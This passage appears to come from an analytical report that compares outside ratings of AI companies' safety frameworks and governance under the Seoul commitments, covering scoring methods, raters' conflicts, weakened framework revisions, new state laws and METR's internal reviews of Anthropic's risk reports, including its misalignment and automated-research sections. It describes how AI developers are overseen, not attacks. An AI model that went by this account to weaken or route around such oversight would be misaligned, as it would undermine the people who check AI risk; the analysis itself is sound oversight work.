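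SaferAI's additional demands explain only a small part of the low scores. Most companies have published little even about roles and responsibilities. Commitment VI doesn't require them to publish these details, so the lack of detail doesn't prove they broke it.

European regulators expect something similar to SaferAI's standard. The EU's Code of Practice, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. It is more flexible than SaferAI's standard because it involves an internal audit function only "if available". SB 53 is vaguer still, requiring large developers to describe how they are instituting "internal governance practices" without listing any, so almost all the passages in METR's collection might qualify.

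### What the ceiling of 75% means

In SaferAI's ratings, a company would score 75% for governance if it combined the best practices of its peers, including Anthropic's risk officer, G42's committee and external audits, OpenAI's advisory group and board committee, and Microsoft's internal audit. This peer ceiling is the highest of SaferAI's four dimensions and is 55 points above the median governance score.

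Partly because of this gap, Stelling and colleagues think the problem in governance is getting companies to adopt existing arrangements rather than inventing new ones. Each of the main arrangements now appears in at least one AI company's framework. A company considering a risk committee for AI, for example, can read G42's description of one.

The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which is a conflict of interest. G42 has the best score for a management committee and for external audit, which is hardly surprising for a framework written with SaferAI's help and judged on SaferAI's criteria. But without G42 the ceiling would still be about 70%, so the argument doesn't depend on G42's scores.

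It is even less clear what the companies have failed to adopt. Microsoft and Amazon are large, established businesses with long experience in corporate governance, yet they score 24% and 22%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governing frontier AI may need practices that ordinary corporate governance doesn't include. They also suggest that the companies may not have bothered to apply their experience to AI or describe it in their frameworks, or may be under less outside pressure because their models are less capable.

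If the problem is mostly how companies describe their governance, they could fix it with little effort. Amazon scores 0% for internal audit. If it added a sentence like Microsoft's and got the same 50%, its governance score would rise from 22% to 27%. This would be a real improvement only if Amazon's auditors then examined its AI work.

No company scores above 50% for having people who can challenge management or a central team that coordinates all its work on risk. Nvidia scores best on the central team because it describes risk teams with the authority to intervene, but it doesn't spell out their roles. A company could copy others by adding a committee, an officer and an auditor, but nobody has yet published a convincing account of how a worried employee or adviser could stop a release that the leaders want.

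### AI Lab Watch and the Seoul Commitment Tracker

AI Lab Watch's original 2024 scorecard had a category for internal governance. A critic noted at the time that about 30% of the category's points seemed to be for whistleblower policies, and 20% for not using non-disparagement agreements, which stop employees from criticizing a company. The critic asked why the category had no points for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee, both of which SaferAI later included. The critic also thought the scores underrated older companies such as Microsoft and Google, whose procedures and boards constrain their leaders more than a start-up's do.

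Another reader suggested scoring whether companies publish enough for the public to judge their safety culture and governance. Stein-Perlman asked what a company could publish to demonstrate that. He wanted criteria that people could evaluate objectively. He had the same difficulty with Commitment VI.

AI Lab Watch's 2025 scorecard has no category for internal governance. The closest categories are planning, where Google DeepMind leads, and sharing risk information, where Anthropic leads. Google DeepMind's lead on planning doesn't contradict SaferAI's governance scores, because a company can have a good plan for a dangerous future without giving anyone the authority to enforce it.

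The Midas Project built the Seoul Commitment Tracker around the Seoul promises, but the press release in Journal of Cyber Policy reports no separate finding on governance. The grades cover the commitments as a whole, so they don't show whether a company has kept Commitment VI. The count of companies that fell short doesn't show this either, because the press release doesn't specify which components each company missed.

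The apparent disagreement about governance is therefore mostly between METR and SaferAI. AI Lab Watch stopped scoring governance as its own category, and the tracker's announced results don't report it separately.

### Can anyone judge "sufficient resources"?

Commitment VI also requires companies to assign sufficient resources. SaferAI comes closest to checking this. One of its criteria is a risk officer "with sufficient resources", and the checklist adds that the officer must have the relevant staff. Stelling and colleagues quote Anthropic's framework, which lists overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources" among the officer's duties.

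Having a risk officer is useful because it makes somebody responsible for the resources, but it doesn't show how large those resources are. A company with hundreds of safety researchers but no risk officer could get 0% on this criterion, while one whose officer has a tiny staff could score high if its framework described the role well.

SaferAI's criteria for finding unknown risks also cover resources. A company should explain how much time, access and support it gives the experts who search for these risks, and why that is enough. No company scores above 10%.

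METR doesn't mention resources in its definition of accountability. None of the twelve sets of passages it quotes under accountability includes a budget, a number of staff or an amount of computing power. Nvidia comes nearest by mentioning separate teams with "the authority and expertise to intervene", but the quoted passage doesn't give the teams' size.

Even a numerical pledge can be hard to judge. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. One commenter on *Introducing AI Lab Watch* argued that the minimum consistent with this pledge was "quite little", because the amount might be small by 2027 standards. If a company had 100 units of computing power when it made such a pledge and 1,000 four years later, the 20 units it promised would be 2% of its total by then,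 even if it provided them all in the final year.

However, a commenter in the same thread reported that OpenAI employees outside the team had complained that the team had too much computing power and they had too little. So the pledge may have been generous in practice even though its wording was weak. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

Companies could make this part of Commitment VI easier to check by regularly publishing how many people work on their safety frameworks and what share of their computing power those people get. Outsiders could then at least notice a cut. They would still need a standard for what is enough, and the best one available is probably the company's own framework. If a company has promised to test every major model before release and keeps missing its own deadlines, its safety team may be too small, or its leaders may have released models without waiting for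 the team, but outsiders can't tell which.

None of the four checks can currently assess whether a company's resources are sufficient. The table below compares what each check measures for every part of Commitment VI, using the text AGORA reproduces. The AI Lab Watch entries refer to its 2025 scorecard.

| Part of Commitment VI | METR | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch | Seoul Commitment Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
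| Adhere to Commitments I to V | Not measured | Not measured, though promises of audits earn credit | Some relevant conduct, such as testing for dangerous capabilities | Evidence of implementation, as part of an overall grade |
| Have an accountability and governance framework | Whether the company promises any oversight | How fully and firmly it describes twenty arrangements | Not measured | No separate finding announced |
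| Review it continuously | Whether the company intends to update its safety framework | Minor credit under risk culture and transparency | Not measured | No separate finding announced |
| Assign roles | Quoted where a company describes them, but not marked separately | Scores for the risk officer, committees and advisers | Not measured | No separate finding announced |
| Assign responsibilities | Quoted where a company describes them, but not marked separately | Scores for risk owners, go/no-go rules and incident procedures | Not measured | No separate finding announced |
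| Assign sufficient resources | Not measured | Whether the framework provides for a risk officer with staff, but not whether the staff is large enough | Not measured | No separate finding announced |

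## Why the ratings rank companies differently

SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index also ranks Google DeepMind higher, at 2.01 to Meta's 1.32. These results are compatible because the raters assessed different things.

### Written promises and other evidence

Stelling and colleagues note this reversal and attribute it to scoring only what a company commits to in its framework, while other raters also count safety research and model cards. In their view, Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on risk modeling and more detailed ones on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary language.

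Meta's framework describes concrete scenarios, such as a model breaking into a fully patched corporate network without human help, and lists the abilities a model would need to do this. Meta gets 41% for risk modeling, the highest of the twelve companies. It also gets 75% for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent, while Google DeepMind gets 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

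The point about discretionary language is weaker. Stelling and colleagues give the example of Google DeepMind's statement that its mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary". Elsewhere, the paper gives Google DeepMind 75% for the same statement under monitoring whether safeguards still work, the best score on that criterion, while Meta gets 50%. Google DeepMind also leads Meta in risk treatment as a whole, by 27% to 20%, even though that dimension includes the monitoring after release for which the researchers praise Meta. Meta's overall lead comes mainly from risk analysis and governance.

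AI Lab Watch looked for evidence of what companies had done. Its scorecard of 13 July 2025, when Google DeepMind still had 21%, gives enough detail to work out where the gap of about 16 points came from. Multiplying each category score by its weight gives these contributions:

| Category | Google DeepMind's lead over Meta |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 7.6 points |
| Boosting safety research | 3.9 points |
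| Planning | 1.6 points |
| Scheming risk prevention | 1.3 points |
| Sharing risk information | 1.0 points |
| Preparation for extreme security | 0.6 points |
| Misuse prevention | 0.5 points |

Nearly half of Google DeepMind's lead over Meta in AI Lab Watch's ratings comes from risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind scored 29% in this category and Meta scored 1%. SaferAI gave Meta credit for promising to model threats carefully, but AI Lab Watch gave Meta almost no credit for the testing it had done. Research accounts for about a quarter of the lead, so Google DeepMind would still have been well ahead if AI Lab Watch had ignored research.

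SaferAI's earlier results fit this explanation. In 2024, when SaferAI also read model cards and research papers, Google DeepMind ranked second behind Anthropic, according to TIME. Google DeepMind fell behind OpenAI and Meta once SaferAI read only the frameworks, though by then Meta had published its first framework and SaferAI had changed its criteria.

SaferAI rates only the frameworks, so its rating of Google DeepMind also leaves out some criticism of the company. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told TIME that the company's release of Gemini 2.5 without safety information was an "egregious failure". But SaferAI's method doesn't subtract points for a late model card or add points for good research.

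### How much the weights matter

SaferAI's total is the unweighted average of four dimension scores. Meta scored 23% for risk identification, 27% for risk analysis, 20% for risk treatment and 15% for governance. Google DeepMind scored 22%, 21%, 27% and 11%, in the same order. The table shows their totals under other weightings.

| Weighting | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's four equal weights | 21.3% | 20.3% |
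| Without risk identification | 20.7% | 19.7% |
| Without risk analysis | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| Without risk treatment | 21.7% | 18.0% |
| Without governance | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| Risk treatment counted twice | 21.0% | 21.6% |

The one-point gap between the companies comes from governance. Meta scores four points higher there, partly because it describes a leadership team that approves releases, and those four points become one because governance makes up a quarter of the total. Each company's other three scores add up to 70, so without governance the companies would tie at 23.3%.

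Stelling and colleagues weight the four dimensions equally, at 25% each. That is a sensible default, but the evidence doesn't show that 25% is a better weight for risk treatment than 35%. Someone who cares more about safeguards than about committees could reasonably give risk treatment more weight. If it counted for more than about 34% of the total, with the other three dimensions sharing the rest equally, Google DeepMind would be ahead.

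Even the tie depends on Meta's risk analysis score, which is 27% in the paper's tables but 30% in its text. With 30%, Meta's total would be 22%, and it would stay ahead if governance is excluded. The discrepancy changes Meta's total by about three-quarters of a point, nearly as much as the gap between the companies.

The two companies are best treated as level on SaferAI's measure. The larger gaps are more reliable, especially where one company leads in every dimension. OpenAI scores higher than both Meta and Google DeepMind in all four dimensions, so it would rank above them however the dimensions were weighted. AI Lab Watch's ranking of Google DeepMind over Meta would also hold under any weighting, because Google DeepMind leads in all seven categories.

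Equal totals can also hide large differences. xAI and Nvidia both have 16%, but xAI gets 22% for risk identification and only 5% for risk treatment (the safeguards it promises), while Nvidia gets 14% for each.

### Why percentages from two raters can't be compared

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch both gave Google DeepMind 20%, but the match is a coincidence. A company would earn 100% from SaferAI by documenting every practice on SaferAI's list, and 100% from AI Lab Watch by doing everything on Zach Stein-Perlman's quite different list.

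For the same reason, Meta's scores of 21% and 5% don't show that SaferAI is four times as generous as the other rater. Averaging them to 13% wouldn't give a fair score either, because the result would depend on how each rater set its scale. A rater that added ten very difficult criteria would lower every company's percentage without learning anything new about the companies.

Rankings are easier to compare than percentages, if you use only the six companies both groups rated: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The two groups agree on which company is better in twelve of the fifteen possible pairs. They clearly disagree on how Google DeepMind compares with Meta and with OpenAI. In the remaining pair, SaferAI puts Microsoft two points above xAI, while AI Lab Watch gives both 3%.

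Both clear disagreements involve Google DeepMind, which AI Lab Watch ranks higher each time. The most likely reason is that Google DeepMind does more safety work than its framework commits it to. Whether that should count in its favor depends on what the reader wants to know. Its research and testing are better evidence than the framework of what it does now, but the company could stop either without breaking a promise in its framework.

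The July 2026 grades from the Future of Life Institute show a similar pattern. Google DeepMind is only slightly ahead of Meta on safety frameworks (C to C-) but a full letter grade ahead on risk assessment (C+ to D+).

### Which companies appear in a ranking

Meta comes fourth in both SaferAI's ranking and AI Lab Watch's, but SaferAI ranked twelve companies and AI Lab Watch only seven. The groups also differ in how they treat a signatory that published nothing.

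| Group | Companies covered | What happens to a signatory with no framework |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Twelve in its comparison, all twenty signatories on its list | METR names it on the list |
| SaferAI | The twelve with frameworks | SaferAI doesn't score it |
| AI Lab Watch | Seven leading developers, six of them signatories | None of the seven was in this position |
| Midas Project | The sixteen original signatories | The Midas Project grades it with the others |

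SaferAI scores only companies that published a framework, so Cohere, which published one, ranks last, while Mistral AI, which didn't, gets no score. Stelling and colleagues name Mistral AI and five other companies without frameworks in a footnote, but a reader who looks only at the scores won't see them. A company that cared only about avoiding a bad score would therefore do better not to publish a framework.

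Leaving out the eight signatories without a framework for severe risks also raises SaferAI's median score. If SaferAI had included them and given them zero, the median would have been between 10% and 11% instead of 18%. IBM and Samsung might have earned a few points for the related documents they published, but that would probably have changed the median little. The 18% is therefore too high as an estimate for all twenty companies that signed in Seoul.

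Still, SaferAI had a good reason to rate only companies with frameworks, because it wanted to compare what the frameworks contained. Covering all twelve of those companies also brought in good practices from smaller ones, which SaferAI would have missed by rating only the leaders.

AI Lab Watch's narrower selection suits readers worried mainly about the companies closest to building dangerous systems. But it left out fourteen of the twenty signatories, so it can't show how well the group as a whole kept its commitments.

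The Midas Project's selection of companies is the best suited to checking the Seoul promises because it started from the list of signatories. According to the press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, Mistral AI is among the ten companies that fell short. The report leaves out the four late signatories, two of which, MiniMax and 01.AI, still have no framework.

### The raters' own interests

SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which it ranks third. In a February 2025 press release, G42 credited SaferAI and METR with insights that "helped shape the governance and risk mitigation strategies". G42 scores 38% on governance. Without that dimension, its total would fall from 24% to about 20%, and it would drop from third to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

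This doesn't show that SaferAI favored G42. A company that takes advice from risk specialists will probably write down what risk specialists look for, and it may deserve the points. But a reader can't tell from the total whether G42 got good advice or generous marking. Someone with no connection to G42 could rescore its framework on SaferAI's published criteria, which would take only 65 judgments.

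METR, which found all nine of its elements in G42's framework, can't fully serve as that independent second opinion, because it helped G42 too.

METR also has an interest in safety frameworks in general, because it originated the idea. It offers to support companies that are exploring such policies, and its reputation would probably suffer if the policies turned out to be worthless, so it has some reason to read them charitably. It has less reason to favor one company over another, and its comparison doesn't rank them.

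METR is only partly independent of the companies. It accepts no funding from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. It has worked with Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI on pilot risk assessments. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that the organization was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave free access as an example. At the time, METR was still open to donations from some of the companies' employees, but it has since tightened its rules.

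Stein-Perlman had fewer ties to protect. When he launched AI Lab Watch in April 2024, he described it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* as unincorporated, unfunded and unaffiliated with any organization, so no company could threaten his income by withdrawing support. But independence from companies doesn't correct for one person's blind spots, and both the criteria and the weights depended on his view of which dangers matter most.

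The Midas Project is a watchdog that also advocates for responsible AI development, and campaigning groups get more attention for reporting broken promises than kept ones. Its count of companies that fell short is strict because it groups companies that missed one component with companies that published nothing, but it may still be accurate.

The choice of evidence is enough to explain the disagreement about Meta and Google DeepMind. The known interests don't explain it, because METR has worked with both companies and SaferAI's disclosed conflict concerns G42.

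### What a reader can check

Published quotations and reasons are the most useful safeguard, because readers can use them to challenge particular judgments. With SaferAI's, readers can see that the paper treats Google DeepMind's "may be updated" as weak language in one part and gives it 75% in another. Readers can use METR's quotations in the same way, although METR doesn't explain each mark.

SaferAI and AI Lab Watch publish their weights, so a reader who disagrees with them about what matters can recalculate the totals in a few minutes and see whether the order changes. Readers can't do this with a letter grade from the Midas Project alone.

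Disclosing a conflict of interest helps readers see which scores to check, but it doesn't correct those scores. Internal review is also hard for outsiders to assess. Stelling and colleagues discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, which makes the results more consistent but could leave a shared assumption unchallenged.

A rater can quote a company's framework accurately and still miss a stronger or weaker passage a few pages later. A reader who wants to contest a score therefore needs to search the whole framework for the practice in question, not just the quoted passage.

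## Keeping a rating current when companies rewrite their frameworks

A rating applies to one version of a framework, so it can go out of date even if the rater hasn't changed its mind. For example, SaferAI's 34% rating for Anthropic applies to a version that Anthropic replaced in February 2026. To keep a rating current, a rater has to record which version it scored, compare each new version with the old one, rescore the criteria that the changes affect, and ask the company why it made the changes.

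A rater needs a dated copy of the framework's text, because the version number alone may not show that the text has changed. Meta, for example, edited its framework in March 2025 without announcing a new version. Comparing versions is easiest when the company publishes a redline, a copy that marks every deletion and addition. Anthropic lists redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its policy, but not for version 3.0, its biggest rewrite.

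When a company revised its framework during SaferAI's study, Stelling and colleagues rescored the affected criteria, then rechecked the other companies' scores for consistency. Without this recheck, a company could lose points for adding the word "may" while a competitor whose framework already used it kept its points.

A company's reasons for rewriting its framework matter because a weaker text doesn't always mean weaker practice. The company might have simplified its public document while improving its internal procedures, or it might have learned that an old promise was badly designed. But companies don't always answer when asked. According to Axios, four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, including the signatories xAI and Mistral AI, did not respond to the institute's survey.

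### xAI: from "would" to "may"

Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's draft framework of February 2025 with its final version from August. In the draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by trying to get around them. The final version contains no commitment to outside testing of safeguards. In it, xAI writes only that it "may" give outside experts or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications.

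The same thing happened to several other promises. The draft mostly used "would" for xAI's planned actions, while the final version uses "may" throughout. In the draft, xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency, but in the final version it "may notify" them. SaferAI lowered xAI's scores for outside verification, external audit, emergency procedures and information sharing, and the company's total fell from 18% to 16% between July and December 2025.

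SaferAI recorded a decline in xAI's final framework, but under METR's test the framework gained two marks and lost only one. Both results are reasonable, because xAI covered more subjects in the final version but committed itself less firmly on some of them, and METR tests only whether a subject is present.

SaferAI may have missed one passage when it rescored xAI. Its paper still gives the company 25% for a fairly firm commitment to red teaming by experts, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that no commitment to outside testing of safeguards remains. The credit could be left over from the draft or refer to another kind of testing.

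xAI also removed the specific capability thresholds that were in its draft. Stelling and colleagues, citing AI Lab Watch, report that Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack capabilities. xAI therefore released a model in July that was over the line it had drawn in February, and in August it published a framework without the line. This doesn't prove that xAI broke a promise, since the draft applied only to future models that were not yet in development. But a rater who looked only at the August text would not know that there had ever been a threshold to exceed.

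### Google DeepMind: three councils become a "governance function"

Google DeepMind's move from version 2.0 to version 3.0 involved more edits. These are the main ones that Stelling and colleagues identified as weakening the framework:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews decisions | Names the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Trust & Compliance Council | "appropriate governance function" |
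| Safety cases, the written arguments that a model's risk is acceptable | The company "will" update them | The company "may" update them if it considers this necessary |
| Monitoring after release | Lists four kinds of evidence, including incidents of misuse | Refers to "post-market monitoring" |
| Threshold for speeding up AI research | Substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
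| Threshold for cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Competitors | No provision on marginal risk | The company may justify a release by how little risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose |

The old governance wording joined the three councils with "and/or", so it did not specify which of them would review a given decision. But because it named the councils, an outsider could at least ask Google DeepMind who sat on one and when it last met. Outsiders cannot tell from the new wording whether the councils still exist.

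SaferAI lowered Google DeepMind's score for advice to management because of this change. The company's score for oversight outside the board also fell, which takes about one point off its total. Yet the total was 20% in both rounds, so the company probably gained points elsewhere. Readers who compared only the totals would miss these changes.

Removing the numbers also makes future checks harder. An outsider with good data could have disputed whether Google DeepMind's AI had doubled the pace of research compared with 2020–2024. Now that the baseline is "historical rates", the company can choose the comparison period after it has seen the result.

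Stelling and colleagues found no change log or published rationale explaining these changes or xAI's. They complain that outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards, but they don't accuse either company of weakening its practice.

### Anthropic removes its pause commitment

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in every version of its policy up to 2.2 to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic removed it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

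Unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic (2026) explained at length why it had changed its policy. It gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests.** Anthropic had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold. Instead, its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant that the company could no longer argue that the risk was low but still could not show that it was high. Longer studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they ended.
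- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards that one company can't provide.** Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic also argued that if one company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which "could result in a world that is less safe" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

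Version 3.0 drops the pause and instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments", and will grade its own progress toward them. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how its models' capabilities, the threats and the safeguards relate to one another. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report with little or nothing redacted.

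According to thezvi's critical commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Firstpost reported that Anthropic told Business Insider it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. That statement was blunter than the one in Anthropic's own announcement.

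Anthropic's third reason is awkward for its case. The company had promised to pause if it could not provide the safeguards, and it dropped the promise because it expected that to happen. The critics' position has a drawback too, because if Anthropic paused and its competitors did not, the world would have the same dangerous models and one fewer careful developer. Whether that is worse depends on how much Anthropic's pause would influence governments and other companies, which nobody has tested.

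A review panel for the Future of Life Institute's index concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or removed commitments to pause unilaterally, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and one of the institute's reviewers, said in the institute's announcement that companies "have backed away from earlier commitments" to match their safety measures to their models' capabilities.

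However, the commentator who reported the anger in February wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to doubt the new system's reports. He thought the August 2026 edition disclosed a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic could have kept to itself.

### Which ratings still describe the old policy

METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. Comparing the version dates with the rating dates shows which version was in force when each rater did its work.

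| Check | When the rater gathered its evidence | Anthropic's version at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | February 2025 | 2.0 |
| AI Lab Watch | Mid-2025 | 2.2 |
| METR's comparison | December 2025 | 2.2 |
| SaferAI | 2025 | 2.2 |
| Future of Life Institute's index | Until 3 June 2026 | 3.3 |

Only the institute's index is recent enough to cover version 3 of Anthropic's framework. Anthropic issued version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, the day after Axios reported the index's results.

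Anthropic's score might not fall much if SaferAI rated it again, so the change that caused the most public argument could be almost invisible in the total. Anthropic has 50% on the criterion about halting development. If SaferAI cut this to zero, the company's total would drop by less than one point, assuming the criterion has an average weight, or by little more than two points at three times that weight. Anthropic might also gain points for its Risk Reports and external reviews.

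If METR repeated its comparison, it would have to decide whether a measure that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry counts as a commitment by Anthropic. Neither group could save much work by rescoring only the affected criteria, as SaferAI did for xAI, because Anthropic reorganized the whole document.

### Is a weaker framework a broken promise?

The Seoul text supports two readings of these revisions. On the stricter reading, a company that removes its pause has broken Commitment IV, which requires signatories to set out what they will do at a threshold, up to not developing or deploying a model at all. That commitment has no exception for competition. The text does allow companies to change their approach as the science develops, but this is permission to find better ways of keeping their promises and hardly covers dropping one. Anthropic's point about ambiguous tests is a scientific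 reason for a change, but its points about politics and competitors are not.

The more lenient reading is that the signatories always expected to revise their frameworks, and that a company that never did would be neglecting its duty to review them. On this view, removing a sentence from a framework doesn't release a company from what it promised in Seoul. Anthropic would break Commitment IV only if it went ahead with a model whose risks it could not keep within its thresholds. So far it has only revised its framework and given reasons, which the commitments allow.

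The phrase "continuously reviewing" supports the lenient reading less than it seems to. It appears in Commitment VI and refers to a company's internal governance, which includes Google DeepMind's councils but doesn't directly cover pauses or outside testing. Google DeepMind may well have reviewed its governance and decided to reorganize it. But companies also agreed in Commitment VI to assign roles, and a reader can't tell from "appropriate governance function" who has one.

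The strict reading seems better for Anthropic's dropped pause provision, because a framework that no longer commits the company to stopping leaves out something Commitment IV calls for. This is not conclusive, since Anthropic could still set out an equivalent process in its Risk Reports. For xAI and Google DeepMind, the clearest shortcoming is that they did not explain their changes. The Seoul text requires companies to give reasons when they change their approach, and an outsider can check whether they did without judging whether the new approach is worse.

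### Who still follows the changes

At the end of 2026, METR's archive is the most useful starting point because it keeps old versions of companies' frameworks, but it doesn't include assessments of the changes. SaferAI has the best method for assessing them but has not published a new round of scores, and AI Lab Watch has been unmaintained since September 2025.

The Midas Project now tracks changes to safety policies, and violations of them, on a dashboard called Watchtower. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern in which commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model. The Midas Project is a campaigning group, so readers should check the individual entries rather than rely on the pattern. Still, after a company revises its framework, a dated list of changes is more useful to readers than a grade from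 2025.

The University of California, Berkeley published a separate assessment in April 2026. According to eWeek, it compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. It found that the companies followed these practices to varying degrees and called for better documentation and controls, particularly in assessing risks and managing models after release. The assessment may have used the practices that Berkeley published in its *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* (2025).

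The Berkeley assessment is more recent than SaferAI's ratings and makes a similar criticism of documentation. But it covers only four of the twenty signatories and measures them against recommended practice rather than their Seoul commitments, so it can't replace new SaferAI ratings for companies such as G42 or Naver.

### What the new laws add

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. Those that don't now risk a fine as well as a poor rating. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must also publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. xAI and Google DeepMind made the changes described above before this requirement existed.

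*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence because they know most about their models. The law also gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. California still has to settle some basic questions, including how detailed a framework must be. If the state accepts a vague framework, the company will find it easy to comply with.

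The threat of fines could even encourage vagueness, because a company can hardly violate a framework that says "we may pause" instead of "we will pause." Lawmakers have not countered this by prescribing strong promises themselves. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that became law were modest and mirror what the industry already does.

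The law may also apply to a different document from the one outsiders rate. Anthropic says it addresses the requirements of SB 53 and similar laws through public documents that include its Frontier Compliance Framework. SaferAI scored the Responsible Scaling Policy instead because it was more comprehensive. A promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy might earn points from SaferAI without being enforceable in California, and Anthropic could perhaps remove it without having to justify the change to the state.

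Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Auditors could check things that can't be learned from reading the frameworks, such as whether a committee met before a release. How much the public learns will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish.

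### What a reviewer with internal access can find

METR has already tried something similar at Anthropic, with the company's consent, by reviewing the section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on the risks of AI doing AI research. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

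Rating the documents alone could not have produced that finding. SaferAI can assess whether a framework contains a threshold and how clearly the company defines it, but only someone with data on the models can tell whether they have crossed it. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

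The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes since the previous report. A reviewer therefore has to establish which version of the threshold applied at the time before judging whether a model had crossed it.

Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Its private version gave a central estimate of just under two and said that more than two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false, but it left out how close to two that guess was and how uncertain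 it was.

An earlier METR review found a plainer mistake in Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR (2026) reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one when it summarized the results. METR called this a significant issue, and a reader who had only the summary could not have noticed it.

Reviewers get different terms of access, which affect how far readers can rely on a review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review from October 2026, drew only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. In November, METR had much more data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything important. Anthropic redacted material from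 the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

Readers can check SaferAI's scores against the quoted passages, but they have to trust METR for much of the November work. They have some reason to do so, because METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. METR also published a conclusion that Anthropic had not reached in its own report.

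This kind of review also takes a lot of staff time. Bot Mutiny puts METR's effort at roughly two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews. At that rate, reviewing all twelve companies with frameworks would take one person more than six years, and the reviews would still cover only AI research and its risks. METR did not examine whether Anthropic's governance works as its policy describes, which an outsider would need to know to judge Commitment VI.
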